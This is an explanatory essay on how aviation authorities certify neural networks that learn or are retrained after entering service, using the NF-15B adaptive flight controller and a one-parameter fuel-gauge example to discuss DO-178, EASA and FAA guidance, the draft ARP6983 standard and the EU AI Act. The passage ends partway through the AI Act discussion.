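# Certifying Safety-Critical Systems That Keep Learning: Evidence About Training Data and Training Correctness

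## Adaptive systems and what a certificate claims

Certification is the procedure by which a public authority determines, from evidence the manufacturer supplies, that a product such as an aircraft or a medical device is safe enough for a stated use. An adaptive system is one whose learned parameters change after it enters service. Most of the difficulty with adaptive systems arises because certification was developed for products that do not change after the authority examines them. Aviation has studied the problem longest in public, largely because a flight controller that adjusts itself to damage might save an aircraft that a fixed controller would lose.

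NASA built and flew one such controller on the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15. The stabilators, the movable tail surfaces, supply most of the aircraft's control in both pitch and roll. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe how the flight computers held the left stabilator at a fixed angle to imitate a jam. A command to raise the nose then produced half the expected pitching moment and also rolled the aircraft. The controller does not need to diagnose the failure. Its neural network works from the difference between the response the designers want and the one the sensors measure. Every 0.0125 seconds, an update rule (the formula by which new data change the parameters) can alter the network's weights, until the error drops below a set threshold. In flight, adaptation generally improved the pitch response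 but seemed to introduce a tendency to oscillate in roll.

Suppose a manufacturer wanted to sell this controller in a civil aircraft and an inspector had to approve it. The inspector could examine the weights before take-off, but the controller would change them after a control surface jammed. The new weights would depend on which surface jammed, at what angle, and how the pilot moved the stick afterwards. The inspector would therefore have to assess the update rule, any limits the designers had put on it, and an argument that everything the rule could produce within those limits was safe. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a research study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), likewise states that nobody can predict an adaptive system's performance without knowing its learning history. At the time, no commercial aircraft used an adaptive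 controller of this type.

### How a network learns, and when

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Most of them are weights, which multiply the signals passed from one unit of the network to the next. Training searches for parameter values that make the function's outputs match a set of examples.

A fuel gauge makes a convenient illustration, because one exists. Wilkinson and colleagues describe how two companies, Goodrich and Barron Associates, trained a network to turn the signals of several tank sensors into a fuel level, a relation too irregular to write down as a formula. Reduce that gauge to one sensor signal *s* and one parameter *w*, so that the reading is *w* × *s*. Take a single training record: the signal is 2 and the recorded level, the label, is 10. If *w* starts at 3, the gauge reads 6. The loss is a number that measures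 how wrong the reading is, and a common choice is the squared error, here (6 − 10)² = 16. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as *w* changes, here 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16. It is negative, so raising *w* will lower the loss. A gradient step moves *w* against the gradient by a small multiple, the step size, say 0.05:

new *w* = 3 − 0.05 × (−16) = 3.8

The gauge now reads 7.6, and the loss has dropped to 5.76. Further steps bring *w* closer to 5, where the reading matches the label.

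A full-sized network repeats this for all its weights together, using back-propagation to calculate the gradient for each weight by working backwards from the output error. The search can also stop at a local minimum, a setting from which every small step makes the loss worse even though a much better setting exists elsewhere. The loss compares a reading with a label rather than with the tank's actual state, so it is reliable only if the label is accurate.

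The two companies fixed their network's parameters after training, which makes it a frozen model. A developer who later wants to improve such a gauge can make a retrained update, which means training a new version away from the running system, checking it, and installing it in place of the old one. Online learning, as on the NF-15B, uses incoming data to change the parameters during operation. Many conventional controllers change their behaviour in flight without learning. They look up their settings by airspeed or temperature in a table that engineers worked out beforehand.

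Both retrained updates and online learning can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data destroys behaviour the network learned earlier. A fuel-gauge network that keeps learning during months of flights with nearly full tanks may lose its accuracy near empty, because the same weights produce its readings in both ranges.

### What certification assumes

The eCFR, the continuously updated online edition of US federal regulations, sets out how an aircraft, engine or propeller design obtains a type certificate. The applicant must define a type design, which consists of the drawings and specifications that fix the product's configuration, along with information on dimensions, materials and processes. It must show that the design meets every applicable requirement, tell the FAA how it showed this, and sign a statement that it has complied. The FAA then examines the type design,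 completes its tests and inspections, and makes its own finding. For an aircraft, this includes finding that no feature or characteristic makes it unsafe in its category. The certificate includes the type design and the operating limitations, and normally stays in force until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends or revokes it.

The same regulations assume a fixed product even in their testing procedure. Without special authorisation, nobody may change an aircraft or part after the applicant shows that it conforms to its design and before the FAA tests it. A controller that kept adapting during that interval would at least raise the question of whether the FAA was testing the same article.

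The amount of evidence needed depends on how much harm a failure could cause. Civil aviation assigns functions and components an assurance level, from A, where failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it has no effect on safety, and higher levels require more work from the applicant. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, likewise holds that the effort for artificial intelligence should match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system. A network that suggests maintenance dates may therefore need very different evidence from one that moves a stabilator, even if their mathematics is identical.

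Later changes also need approval. Under the eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operational characteristics or any other characteristic that affects airworthiness. Nearly all other changes are major. For a major change, the applicant must supply data, show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the requirements, and certify that they do. A change that invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification is automatically significant. The applicant must then generally meet current requirements in the affected areas, even if the original certificate was based on older ones.

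A frozen model fits this scheme reasonably well, because there is one design and all the evidence can exist before approval. The specification is harder to fit. In ordinary software, a reviewer can read the rules in the code. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) write in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* that machine learning moves the specification from the code to the data and the learning process. EASA likewise holds that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. Reading the weights does not help much. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, inspection often cannot connect a network to its requirements, so the applicant has to demonstrate the connection through the network's behaviour. They also require proof that a frozen model's learning mechanism is switched off.

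Retrained updates make change control harder. Each version is a definite design, but installing it alters the approved product. One training run can shift every weight in the network, so it is hard to identify an affected area smaller than the whole network. The applicant cannot simply declare the change minor either, because showing that the new weights have no appreciable effect on operation would mean repeating much of the original testing.

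A system that keeps learning in operation has no fixed design. The NF-15B's weights could change every 0.0125 seconds, or eighty times a second, which is too often for an applicant to seek approval for each change. Two initially identical aircraft would hold different weights after a month of different flights. An applicant could reasonably define the type design as the update rule and its limits, so that the changing weights remain within the approved design. This may be the only workable approach, but it makes the evidence much harder to produce. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that continuously varying parameters have infinitely many possible values even within a narrow range, so review, testing and conventional analysis cannot feasibly show that the system meets its requirements at all of them. A tester would not even be sure what output to expect, because the system's state depends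 on learning that the tester did not observe. Understandably, aviation guidance on machine learning has tended to begin with frozen models.

### Separating the claims

The statement "the network was trained properly" combines several claims that need different evidence. One is that the training data were correct (each record matches what it describes), representative (the records reflect the conditions of use), sufficient (there are enough records for both rare and common conditions) and untampered. Data poisoning is deliberate or accidental corruption of training data that changes what the model learns. It matters more for online learning, where no engineer reviews a record before it takes effect.

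Training correctness covers three further claims:

- the training software computes the intended algorithm;
- the run used the declared data and settings;
- the resulting model meets its requirements.

NASA engineers Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002) also made similar distinctions. Their paper, *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, lists separate checks on the training set, the design of the learning algorithm and the stopping criteria, and another to confirm that the weights do not change when engineers load them into the aircraft. It states that code checks cover the network's software, not its training. The guidance concentrates on networks trained in advance and, as the paper acknowledges, does not cover online learning comprehensively.

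The one-parameter gauge shows why these distinctions matter. Suppose its readings must fall within 2 per cent of the recorded level on records that the developer held back from training. Suppose also that the tank was measured with a badly calibrated instrument, which made every label 20 per cent too high. The software has no faults and the run used exactly the declared file, but training sets *w* to 6 instead of 5. The held-back records contain the same error, so the gauge passes. All three claims of training correctness hold, but the gauge shows 12 when the tank contains 10.

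The other failures can be just as hard to notice. If a programming error halves every gradient, a long enough run still ends at 5, and the gauge works. The error matters later, when someone relies on the same code to adapt within seconds in flight. If an engineer loads last month's file by mistake, the gauge may still work, but the audit of this month's file is then evidence about records that never influenced it. And if the tank narrows towards the top, no single value of *w* fits all levels, so the gauge fails its requirement even with good data, good software and a properly recorded run.

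The gauge example also shows a problem that none of these claims addresses, which is that the requirement referred to recorded levels when the crew needs true ones. Tambon and colleagues observe that an algorithm can work as its developers trained it to but not as they intended. They report that an FAA proposal, the Overarching Properties, treats this separately as "intent", which requires the defined behaviour to be correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.

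Data collected in flight can be flawed in a way that no check of individual records would catch. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report that as the NF-15B's pilots grew familiar with the stuck stabilator, they began, without noticing, to push the stick diagonally during what was essentially a pitch task. Pitch rate and roll rate then tended to vary together, which could affect how the network adjusted its weights. Even if the sensors measured everything accurately, a few minutes of one pilot's flying might include too few cases where the two rates varied independently.

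### What a formal proof needs

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model or program satisfies a precisely stated property for every input in a stated set. Its attraction is the word "every", since a test covers only the inputs that someone tried. The proof needs a model *f* with parameters *w*, a property *P* and a set of inputs *X*, and it establishes that

for every *x* in *X*, *P*(*x*, *f*(*x*; *w*)) holds.

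Suppose the gauge's signal *s* ranges from 0 to 10, the true level is 5*s*, and the property is that the reading is never off by more than 0.5. If training ended at *w* = 4.96, the error is 0.04*s*, which is at most 0.4 anywhere in the range. This short calculation proves the property for infinitely many signals. The algebra is far harder for real networks because they are nonlinear, but the statement has the same form.

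In online learning, the parameters follow *w*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*w*ₜ, *d*ₜ), where *U* is the update rule and *d*ₜ is the data arriving at time *t*. The property must then also hold at every time *t* and for every sequence of data in some stated set *D*. This is easy to prove if the update rule never lets *w* leave the interval from 4.95 to 5.05, because the error then stays within 0.5 whatever data arrive, including poisoned data. The NF-15B's designers also limited the size of their network's weights. But the proof for the gauge does not show that learning improves it, and it depends on the true level remaining 5*s*. If the sensor degrades and the factor becomes 6, the limits prevent *w* from reaching 6, and the theorem, though still valid, no longer applies to the sensor in use. Adaptive systems are meant to handle such changes, so their requirements have to refer to something that stays the same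 when the change occurs. On the NF-15B, that was the desired response of the whole aircraft to the stick.

The claim "the system learns from the correct data" is not yet in a form that can be proved. It does not specify a set of inputs, and "correct" describes how a record relates to a physical tank, while a proof can use only the record. Parts of the claim can be made precise. A program can check that every label lies between empty and full, or that the training file is identical to the one the auditors approved. One can also assume a limit on measurement error and prove what follows for the model, but checking whether the instrument in the tank stayed within that limit requires a second instrument.

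## What happens when existing software rules are applied to a system that learns

Civil aviation already has detailed rules for software in DO-178, a standard maintained by RTCA, a private association of aeronautical organisations. Edition B appeared in 1992 and edition C in 2011. The FAA accepts compliance with DO-178 as one way to show that airborne software is fit for approval. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, points out that nobody has defined the alternatives, so developers generally treat the standard as compulsory. Several groups of engineers have gone through its requirements one by one to see whether an adaptive system could meet them.

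### What DO-178 requires

DO-178 assumes that the requirements for the whole system are correct and complete. The software team turns them into high-level requirements, which describe what the software must do, and then into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from. The team must also maintain traceability, which means linking each requirement to those above and below it, and the low-level requirements to the source code. Following the links down shows whether the team has left anything out, and following them up reveals code that no requirement calls for, which can itself be a hazard.

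Tests come from the requirements and must include both normal and abnormal inputs. A structural coverage analysis then measures how much of the code the tests exercised. At assurance level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also produce both outcomes of every decision. Level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage, which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

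Suppose the one-sensor fuel gauge has one line of code that reports a fault if *s* is below 0 or above 10, and another that otherwise calculates the reading as *w* × *s*. Three tests, with *s* at −1, 5 and 11, achieve full coverage at level A whether training ended at *w* = 5 or *w* = 50. In this gauge, the test at *s* = 5 would still show that *w* = 50 is wrong, because the tester expects a reading of 25. In a large network, the same few lines of code process thousands of weights, so a handful of tests can execute every line without checking most of what the network learned.

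### The demands that become harder

Jacklin, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, condensed DO-178B into 25 guidelines and marked whether each is harder to satisfy for an adaptive controller than for a conventional one. For 19 of them his answer is no, although he adds that the safety assessment would be more complex. Those 19 include the coding standards, the source code, configuration management and quality records. He marks six as harder:

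- **Performance requirements.** Engineers specify conventional controllers using gain margin and phase margin, which measure how far a controller is from instability. These measures lose their meaning when the controller changes its own gains.
- **Software requirements, including derived ones.** Designers may have only a rough idea of what the controller should do in the conditions it is meant to handle.
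- **The verification plan.** No established procedure shows that the learning reaches a correct solution quickly enough.
- **Test cases and procedures.** Several sets of weights may work equally well, or none may, so a tester cannot simply compare the learned weights with the right ones.
- **Life-cycle data.** Developers tend to tune a controller in simulation until it works and keep no record of the attempts that failed.
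- **The Plan for Software Aspects of Certification.** In this document the applicant tells the authority how it intends to comply. There was no approved adaptive controller whose plan an applicant could follow.

The difficulties start with the requirements. Jacklin notes that it may not be settled whether an adaptive controller should always be active or only when the pilot enables it. The choice could affect how much evidence is needed, because a controller that the pilot switches on might qualify as an aid and face less demanding rules. He mentions a Garmin autopilot whose wing-leveling button was approved as part of the autopilot, not as an automatic adaptive controller.

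Another problem is that, under DO-178B, a team should define its tests and pass criteria before writing any code. Developers of adaptive controllers usually find workable learning rates by trial and error, so they do not know beforehand which rates they will need to test.

Jacklin also sees a problem with redundancy. A standard protection against software errors is to have two teams write the same function in different ways and compare the outputs. Two adaptive controllers could take different paths to the same safe state and disagree along the way without either being at fault. Loosening the comparison to allow such differences might also let a real error through.

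### A closer reading with one chosen controller

The answers depend partly on the kind of adaptive system. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) surveys the intelligent and adaptive algorithms proposed for civil aviation, groups them by approach, and identifies the certification gaps for each. The avionics company Rockwell Collins and the research firm Smart Information Flow Technologies did the study under a NASA contract. It too traces the general difficulty to certification's assumption that a product's behaviour is fixed before operation begins.

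Wilkinson and colleagues also began by classifying adaptive systems. Their taxonomy separates them by purpose (control, monitoring or planning), by learning method, by what changes (for example, parameters or structure), by where the adaptation takes place, and by whether it is continuous or triggered, bounded or unbounded. They found adaptive systems too varied for a general conclusion about DO-178, so they examined its objectives for one example.

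The team's example is a flight controller that learns on board by comparing the aircraft's response with a model of the expected response. It uses its updated parameters only when triggered by, for example, a pilot command, a health-monitoring system or a failure. Its parameters must stay within ranges that guarantee stability, and its control error must shrink to almost zero. The team excluded frozen models. It also excluded controllers that take their gains from a table, because the standard methods already work for them, and genetic algorithms and self-modifying programs, because they seemed extremely difficult to model.

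The team chose a controller that a computer model could represent accurately enough for automated analysis. The team's finding that formal methods can do much of the work is therefore less surprising than it would be for an adaptive system chosen at random.

An appendix explains the purpose of each DO-178 objective, why an adaptive system might have trouble meeting it, and which techniques might help.

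**Partitioning** keeps one program from interfering with another's memory or processor time. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that it may be no harder for an adaptive system, which is plausible because the barrier between programs need not depend on the weights. But they see a related difficulty in establishing the longest time a calculation could take. A network of fixed size performs the same number of multiplications whatever it has learned, but one that adds neurons during operation, or repeats a search until it converges, could miss its deadline.

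**Correct test procedures** need expected outputs. The example controller is deterministic, so a tester who specifies all its starting conditions, including the learned parameters, can calculate those outputs and meet the objective for any one set of weights. Covering every possible set is harder. For the fuel gauge with *w* limited to between 4.95 and 5.05, the error is largest at the two ends, so testing both ends at *s* = 10 covers every value between them. With 1,000 weights, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of end values, and the largest error may not occur at any of them.

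Testers of ordinary software divide large input ranges into equivalence classes, groups of values that should all produce the same kind of behaviour, and test a few values from each. Wilkinson and colleagues want a similar method for learned parameters and a measure of how much of the learned range the tests have covered, but they state that neither technique was known. They suggest that formal proofs could show that every path through the program works, but concede that such proofs would still not satisfy modified condition/decision coverage.

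**Traceability** is harder to judge. In an ordinary gauge, a low-level requirement might be to multiply the signal by 5, and an engineer could trace that number to the shape of the tank. In a learned gauge, the requirement would be to multiply by whatever value training produced. Every line of code, including those that implement the update rule, can still be linked to a requirement. But the links are meant to reveal missing and unintended behaviour, and much of a network's behaviour comes from the weights rather than the code.

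DO-178C has objectives for a file of parameter data that the program reads, and a frozen network's weights might be treated as such a file. An applicant could verify the file once and protect it from alteration. But a network that learns in operation would overwrite the file after the applicant had verified it.

### Safety objectives for the whole system

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that DO-178 alone cannot provide adequate assurance for an adaptive system, because it begins with requirements that someone else must get right. They therefore propose five safety objectives for the aircraft system as a whole, which the applicant would establish before the software work:

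- During development, the applicant ensures that the learning is stable and converges.
- In operation, monitors check that this remains true and that the assumptions behind it still hold.
- The adaptive part controls the aircraft only when that is appropriate.
- Switching it on or off does not cause a dangerous jolt.
- It does not adapt to noise, or drift away from a good solution, when the flight provides no useful data.

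The last objective covers a failure that ordinary software verification could easily miss. During a long, steady cruise, there may be almost no control error to learn from, and sensor noise can make up most of what remains. A controller that keeps adjusting its weights may then slowly get worse, even though its code meets the software requirements. One proposed remedy is a dead band, which makes the learning ignore signals below a certain size. For the objective on switching, the team suggests blending the conventional and adaptive commands gradually. Proofs about stability, and about how varied the data must be, would support several of the objectives.

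The proposal may not work for the controllers that might be most valuable, because it depends on known parameter ranges and a fallback if the controller goes outside them. In an earlier part of the same study, Wilkinson and colleagues warn that both may be infeasible when learning sets the control parameters directly. They also say this kind of control may be the only way to keep an aircraft stable after a change far outside what its designers expected. Without known ranges or a fallback, the case for approving such a controller might depend entirely on analysis completed before it entered service.

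They nevertheless expect their approach to fit the existing regulatory framework without major change. That may be true of the wording of the rules, but it is less well supported in practice, because they also acknowledge that some of the analysis and modelling tools did not yet exist.

### Whether existing methods are enough

Jacklin argues that an applicant can write requirements, performance criteria and a test plan for an adaptive controller, but that DO-178B provides no measure of whether they are adequate. The FAA decides that together with a designated engineering representative, an engineer it authorises to help assess compliance. With no certified adaptive controller to compare against, they would have little basis for deciding. Jacklin is responding to some software developers who have argued that an adaptive system can satisfy all of DO-178B with ordinary methods. In reporting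 their view, he cites a 2005 conference presentation by V. Santhanam on certifying adaptive flight control at level A.

Jacklin's argument is stronger, although his objection also applies to conventional software, because DO-178B does not prove that any test plan is good enough. But inspectors of conventional software can draw on long experience of which practices have produced reliable aircraft. Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, similarly argues that standards in general work well in conservative fields, where they can incorporate lessons from earlier systems, and probably less well where innovation moves faster than experience. DO-178B does measure test completeness numerically, through structural coverage, but that is one of the measures that stop being informative when the behaviour is in the weights.

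Rushby's alternative is a safety case, a structured argument that sets out the safety claims and the evidence for each. Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend one. Jacklin is more cautious and leaves open whether showing that a developer followed every best practice also shows that the system is safe, though he admits that software could meet the DO-178B guidelines and still be unsafe.

In all these studies, experts analyzed documents. None of them took an adaptive controller through an actual certification and recorded where it failed, and they do not always agree. Jacklin marks traceability and tool qualification (the approval of software that developers use to build or check other software) as no harder than usual, while Wilkinson and colleagues list difficulties with both. They may disagree about traceability because they asked different questions. A team can produce traceability links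 without learning much from them.

The Honeywell engineers on the FAA study had already published a similar analysis for NASA, Wilkinson, Lynch and Bharadwaj's *Final report, regulatory considerations for adaptive systems* (2013), so the FAA study does not independently confirm the earlier work. The 2016 analysis is also incomplete, because the researchers ran short of resources and could not decide whether some objectives presented special difficulties.

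These readings of the standards are most convincing when they identify an objective that assumes fixed behaviour, because anyone with the standard can check the reasoning. They are much weaker evidence that the suggested remedies would work. Wilkinson and colleagues recommended trying their method on a real adaptive system, up to and including flight tests. Nguyen (2018) still discussed certification gaps in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, a NASA presentation given ten years after Jacklin's paper.

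### Evidence for networks trained in advance

Around 2020, much of the work on certification turned from adaptive control to machine learning more broadly. The *AFE 87 Final Report* (2020) from AVSI, an aerospace research cooperative, gives an overview of deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) and discusses certification challenges. AVSI (2020) explained that the differences between machine learning and traditional systems could make existing assurance guidance hard to apply, so the project asked what performance-based objectives an applicant should satisfy. In 2021, the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE published a joint *Statement of Concerns*, which compared existing aerospace standards with how developers build machine-learning systems and prepared the ground for their draft standard ARP6983/ED-324.

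NASA's *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed catalogue of evidence. It focuses on frozen models trained on labelled examples, and it allows for retrained updates but does not cover online learning.

The table applies the catalogue's six groups of evidence to a changing network. The last two columns are inferred from what each kind of evidence refers to, assuming the network's task and operating conditions stay the same.

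| Evidence in the NASA catalogue | After a retrained update | During online learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Operating context:** the operational design domain (the stated range of conditions in which the system is meant to work) and an analysis of hazards within it | Remains valid | Remains valid, but must also cover the failures and changes to which the system may adapt |
| **Requirements:** checks that they are complete, consistent and achievable | Remain valid | Need additions on the speed, limits and triggers of learning |
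| **Data:** accurate labels, coverage of the operating conditions, separate training and test sets | Needed again for new records and for the combined data set | Cannot be complete before approval, because the data arrive in operation |
| **Performance:** measured errors compared with stated limits | Needed again | Describes only the weights at the time of measurement |
| **Architecture:** monitors, input filters and a fallback | Largely remains valid, but alarm thresholds need checking | Must work for every set of weights that learning could produce |
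| **Verification:** proofs, tests and simulations of the trained network | Needed again | Applies to one set of weights unless the analysis includes the update rule |

For the performance evidence alone, Agogino and colleagues want developers to measure a network three times: after training, when it is complete, and after converting it into the form that will run on the aircraft's computer. Conversion can involve removing unused connections or other optimisations, so a good result on the training computer is not enough. A retrained update would need all three measurements again.

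These measurements are meant to show that the network generalises, meaning it performs as required on inputs it did not encounter during development. Nobody can measure its error on all future inputs, so the developer estimates that error on a test set. This works if the test records are independent of the training records and come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. If an airline adds last month's flights to the training set for an update, and some of those flights are also in the old test set, the updated network may score well because it was trained on them. The test data may then need replacing even though every record is accurate.

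Some verification evidence is tied even more closely to one version. Agogino and colleagues describe a method that extracts rules from a trained network, such as "if these neurons are active, the output will be *runway*". An engineer can check such a rule for a whole group of inputs instead of one image at a time. Retraining can change what each neuron responds to, so the old rule may no longer hold even if the updated network recognises runways just as well. The developer would have to extract the rules again before checking them.

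Traceability is a problem even for a frozen network, because its training data effectively contains its low-level requirements. Agogino and colleagues note that if the inputs are quantities such as airspeed, altitude and temperature, a developer can easily connect them to the stated operating conditions. Camera images are much harder to connect, since no individual pixel corresponds to a requirement about runways. An adaptive flight controller that uses a few measured quantities may therefore be easier to trace than a frozen vision network, even though the controller's weights keep changing.

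Agogino and colleagues identify relevant and necessary kinds of evidence, but their catalogue does not settle Jacklin's question about adequacy because it leaves open how much evidence would be sufficient for a given level of risk. They also note that measures of a network's performance are hard to translate into safety objectives. A manufacturer planning monthly updates could use the catalogue to list the tests it must repeat, but would still have to agree with the authority on how many test records each update needs and how large an error is acceptable.

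## What the authorities accept today

In Europe, that discussion has had a formal starting point since April 2022, when EASA issued special condition SC-AI-01. A special condition is an extra requirement for a design with a novel feature that the existing specifications do not adequately cover. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), which contains the condition, explains that applicants in recent projects had proposed to build neural networks into their systems. The condition refers to the specifications for small aeroplanes. It requires the applicant to plan the development around EASA's first concept paper on machine learning and to show compliance with each of its applicable objectives.

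EASA had published the paper four months earlier as non-binding guidance, but the paper's objectives became conditions of approval for projects under the special condition.

### EASA's limits on learning and on risk

The latest final version of EASA's concept paper is Issue 2, from March 2024. Its guidance covers offline learning, where the model is "frozen" at the time of approval, "but not online learning processes".

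Issue 2 also sorts systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1 the system assists a person, who makes the decisions. At Level 2 it can select and carry out actions while a person oversees it and can override it, and at Level 3 it has full authority to decide and act. Issue 2 covers only Levels 1 and 2. A system's level does not depend on whether it keeps learning. A network that suggests maintenance dates could keep learning in service, and a frozen network could in principle fly an aircraft by itself.

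EASA also limits applications by assurance level. For supervised learning, meaning training on labelled examples, it will initially refuse applications that include items at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in unlabelled data, it will accept only level D. EASA says this is because there is little operational experience with the guidance and because it cannot yet offer an acceptable way to comply with several of the hardest objectives.

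If two independent items must both fail before a function fails, aviation practice may allow each item a lower level than the function itself. EASA does not allow this inside a machine-learning constituent, its term for a trained model together with the processing of its inputs and outputs. An applicant therefore cannot lower a network from level B to level C by placing a second network beside it. The NF-15B's controller would fall outside the guidance for two separate reasons. It learned in flight, and a component that moves a stabilator would probably be at level A or B.

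For the systems it does cover, EASA replaces the usual V-shaped development process with a W-shaped one. In a V, engineers work down from requirements to detailed design and then back up through tests at each stage. The W adds a second V for learning. For the one-sensor fuel gauge, the steps would be roughly these:

1. Engineers set the requirement, for example that the reading is never off by more than 0.5 for signals from 0 to 10.
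2. They collect and check records, and divide them into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
3. They train the model and verify it against the requirement.
4. They convert the verified model into the form that will run in the aircraft, and check that the conversion has not degraded it.
5. They integrate the gauge with the rest of the aircraft and verify the complete system.

The developer can repeat the affected steps for a retrained update before anyone installs it. Online learning would repeat steps 2 and 3 in flight, after step 5, when nobody could reject a bad set of records or a bad model.

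### The European rules under preparation

The concept paper is not yet law. EASA describes Issue 2 as a basis for formal rules, and it published the first proposal for them, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the proposal sets general standards for systems that assist people or cooperate with them (Levels 1 and 2). Public comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to them. EASA had also not yet published a second proposal, which is meant to apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation.

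EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 3 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3 systems, symbolic AI (which reasons with explicit rules) and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards).

Reinforcement learning, which is easily confused with online learning, can be completed before a system enters service. A developer can train a controller on millions of simulated landings, fix its weights, and submit the frozen model. The same algorithm could also keep adjusting the weights during passenger flights. New guidance on reinforcement learning could therefore be extensive and still not allow a model to change in service.

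### The FAA's "learned" and "learning" systems

The FAA has proceeded case by case. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, compare the two authorities from the manufacturers' viewpoint. According to the paper, the European authority writes standards before approving applications, while the FAA learns from applications before writing standards.

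The FAA's main instrument is the issue paper, which records how one applicant will show that a novel feature complies with existing regulations. Collins Aerospace used this process for a low-risk network that suggests cruising altitudes. The FAA and an applicant can reach such an agreement before a general standard exists, but another manufacturer with a different network may have to negotiate its own.

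The FAA set out its wider policy in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. One of the roadmap's guiding principles separates "learned" AI, a static model whose training is over, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt in operation. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that initial approvals will focus on static models. They also note that the roadmap does not yet prescribe detailed certification rules, so it provides no method for approving a system that keeps learning.

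A retrained version of a system counts as "learned" because its training ended before installation, but the ordinary rules for design changes still apply to it.

Two other principles in the roadmap might eventually help learning systems. The FAA wants to begin with narrow, low-criticality functions and expand as confidence grows. It also sees experimental aircraft, drones and cargo operations as ways to gain early experience at lower risk. Neither principle authorises online learning, but an applicant could use both to argue for a limited trial.

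### The draft standard and the FAA's objection to it

Both authorities would like to rely on a common industry standard, as they do for ordinary software with DO-178C. The candidate is ARP6983/ED-324, a joint draft by SAE and EUROCAE. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, gives the first issue's scope as non-adaptive, supervised machine learning up to level C. An applicant cannot use the standard if the hazard analysis calls for a higher level.

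Progress on the standard has been slow. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. It gives a target of June 2027 for a report on what the standard would need for reinforcement learning.

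The standard and EASA's guidance also differ slightly on ground systems. Air traffic control software has its own scale of levels, on which level 1 is the most demanding. The draft standard extends to level 2, while EASA's concept paper initially excludes levels 1 and 2. A developer could therefore follow the standard for a level 2 system and EASA would still not accept the application.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has a more basic objection, that the draft concentrates too much on how developers produce a model and too little on evaluating the model they deploy. In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six engineering characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to turn these into requirements for each system and then show that the deployed system meets them.

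The table applies them to the fuel gauge from the earlier sections. Training finished at *w* = 4.96, the true level is 5*s*, and signals are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The figures are illustrative.

| Characteristic | What it describes | The fuel gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the data used for modelling | On a record with signal 2 and level 10, the gauge reads 9.92 |
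| Behaviour | What the model does inside its operational design domain, and outside it | From 0 to 10 it reads 4.96*s*; at 11 it should report a fault |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error in use | The average error is 0.2 |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output calculation is | Tests might support 95 per cent confidence that the average error is below 0.25 |
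| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | A change of 0.1 in the signal moves the reading by 0.496 |
| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover all valid inputs | Records from nearly full tanks alone would leave low signals uncovered |

The FAA has a good point, since a developer could carry out and document every planned activity and still produce a network that is too sensitive to small changes in its input. An engineer would find that flaw by examining the network, not by reading the training plan.

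Measurements of the finished model cannot replace evidence about its development either. Precision and expected error both depend on reference data, so the gauge with the miscalibrated labels would score well on both. The FAA's characteristics include data completeness, but complete data can still be wrong.

The committee's presentation also suggests that the disagreement may be smaller than it sounds. The draft requires developers to set performance requirements at the system level, and the committee describes its approach to safety as performance-based. It presents a deployed model as ordinary software that is qualified if it is correct and not otherwise. Bezzecchi and colleagues report the FAA's concern secondhand, so it is hard to tell whether the agency wants changes to the standard or additional evidence alongside it.

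For online learning, the test of the deployed model would probably be harder to meet, because every figure in the table depends on *w*, which can change. An applicant could give ranges instead. If the gauge keeps *w* between 4.95 and 5.05, its average error is at most 0.25, and a signal change of 0.1 moves the reading by between 0.495 and 0.505. Calculating such ranges for thousands of interacting weights is much harder. The applicant would also have to show that the data are complete, including records that do not yet exist.

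### European law that provides for continued learning

By contrast, the EU's general law on AI, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), allows a high-risk system to keep learning after its provider has put it on the market, subject to conditions. Three of the Act's articles directly concern the evidence.

Article 10 requires training, validation and test sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The provider must also examine the sets for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

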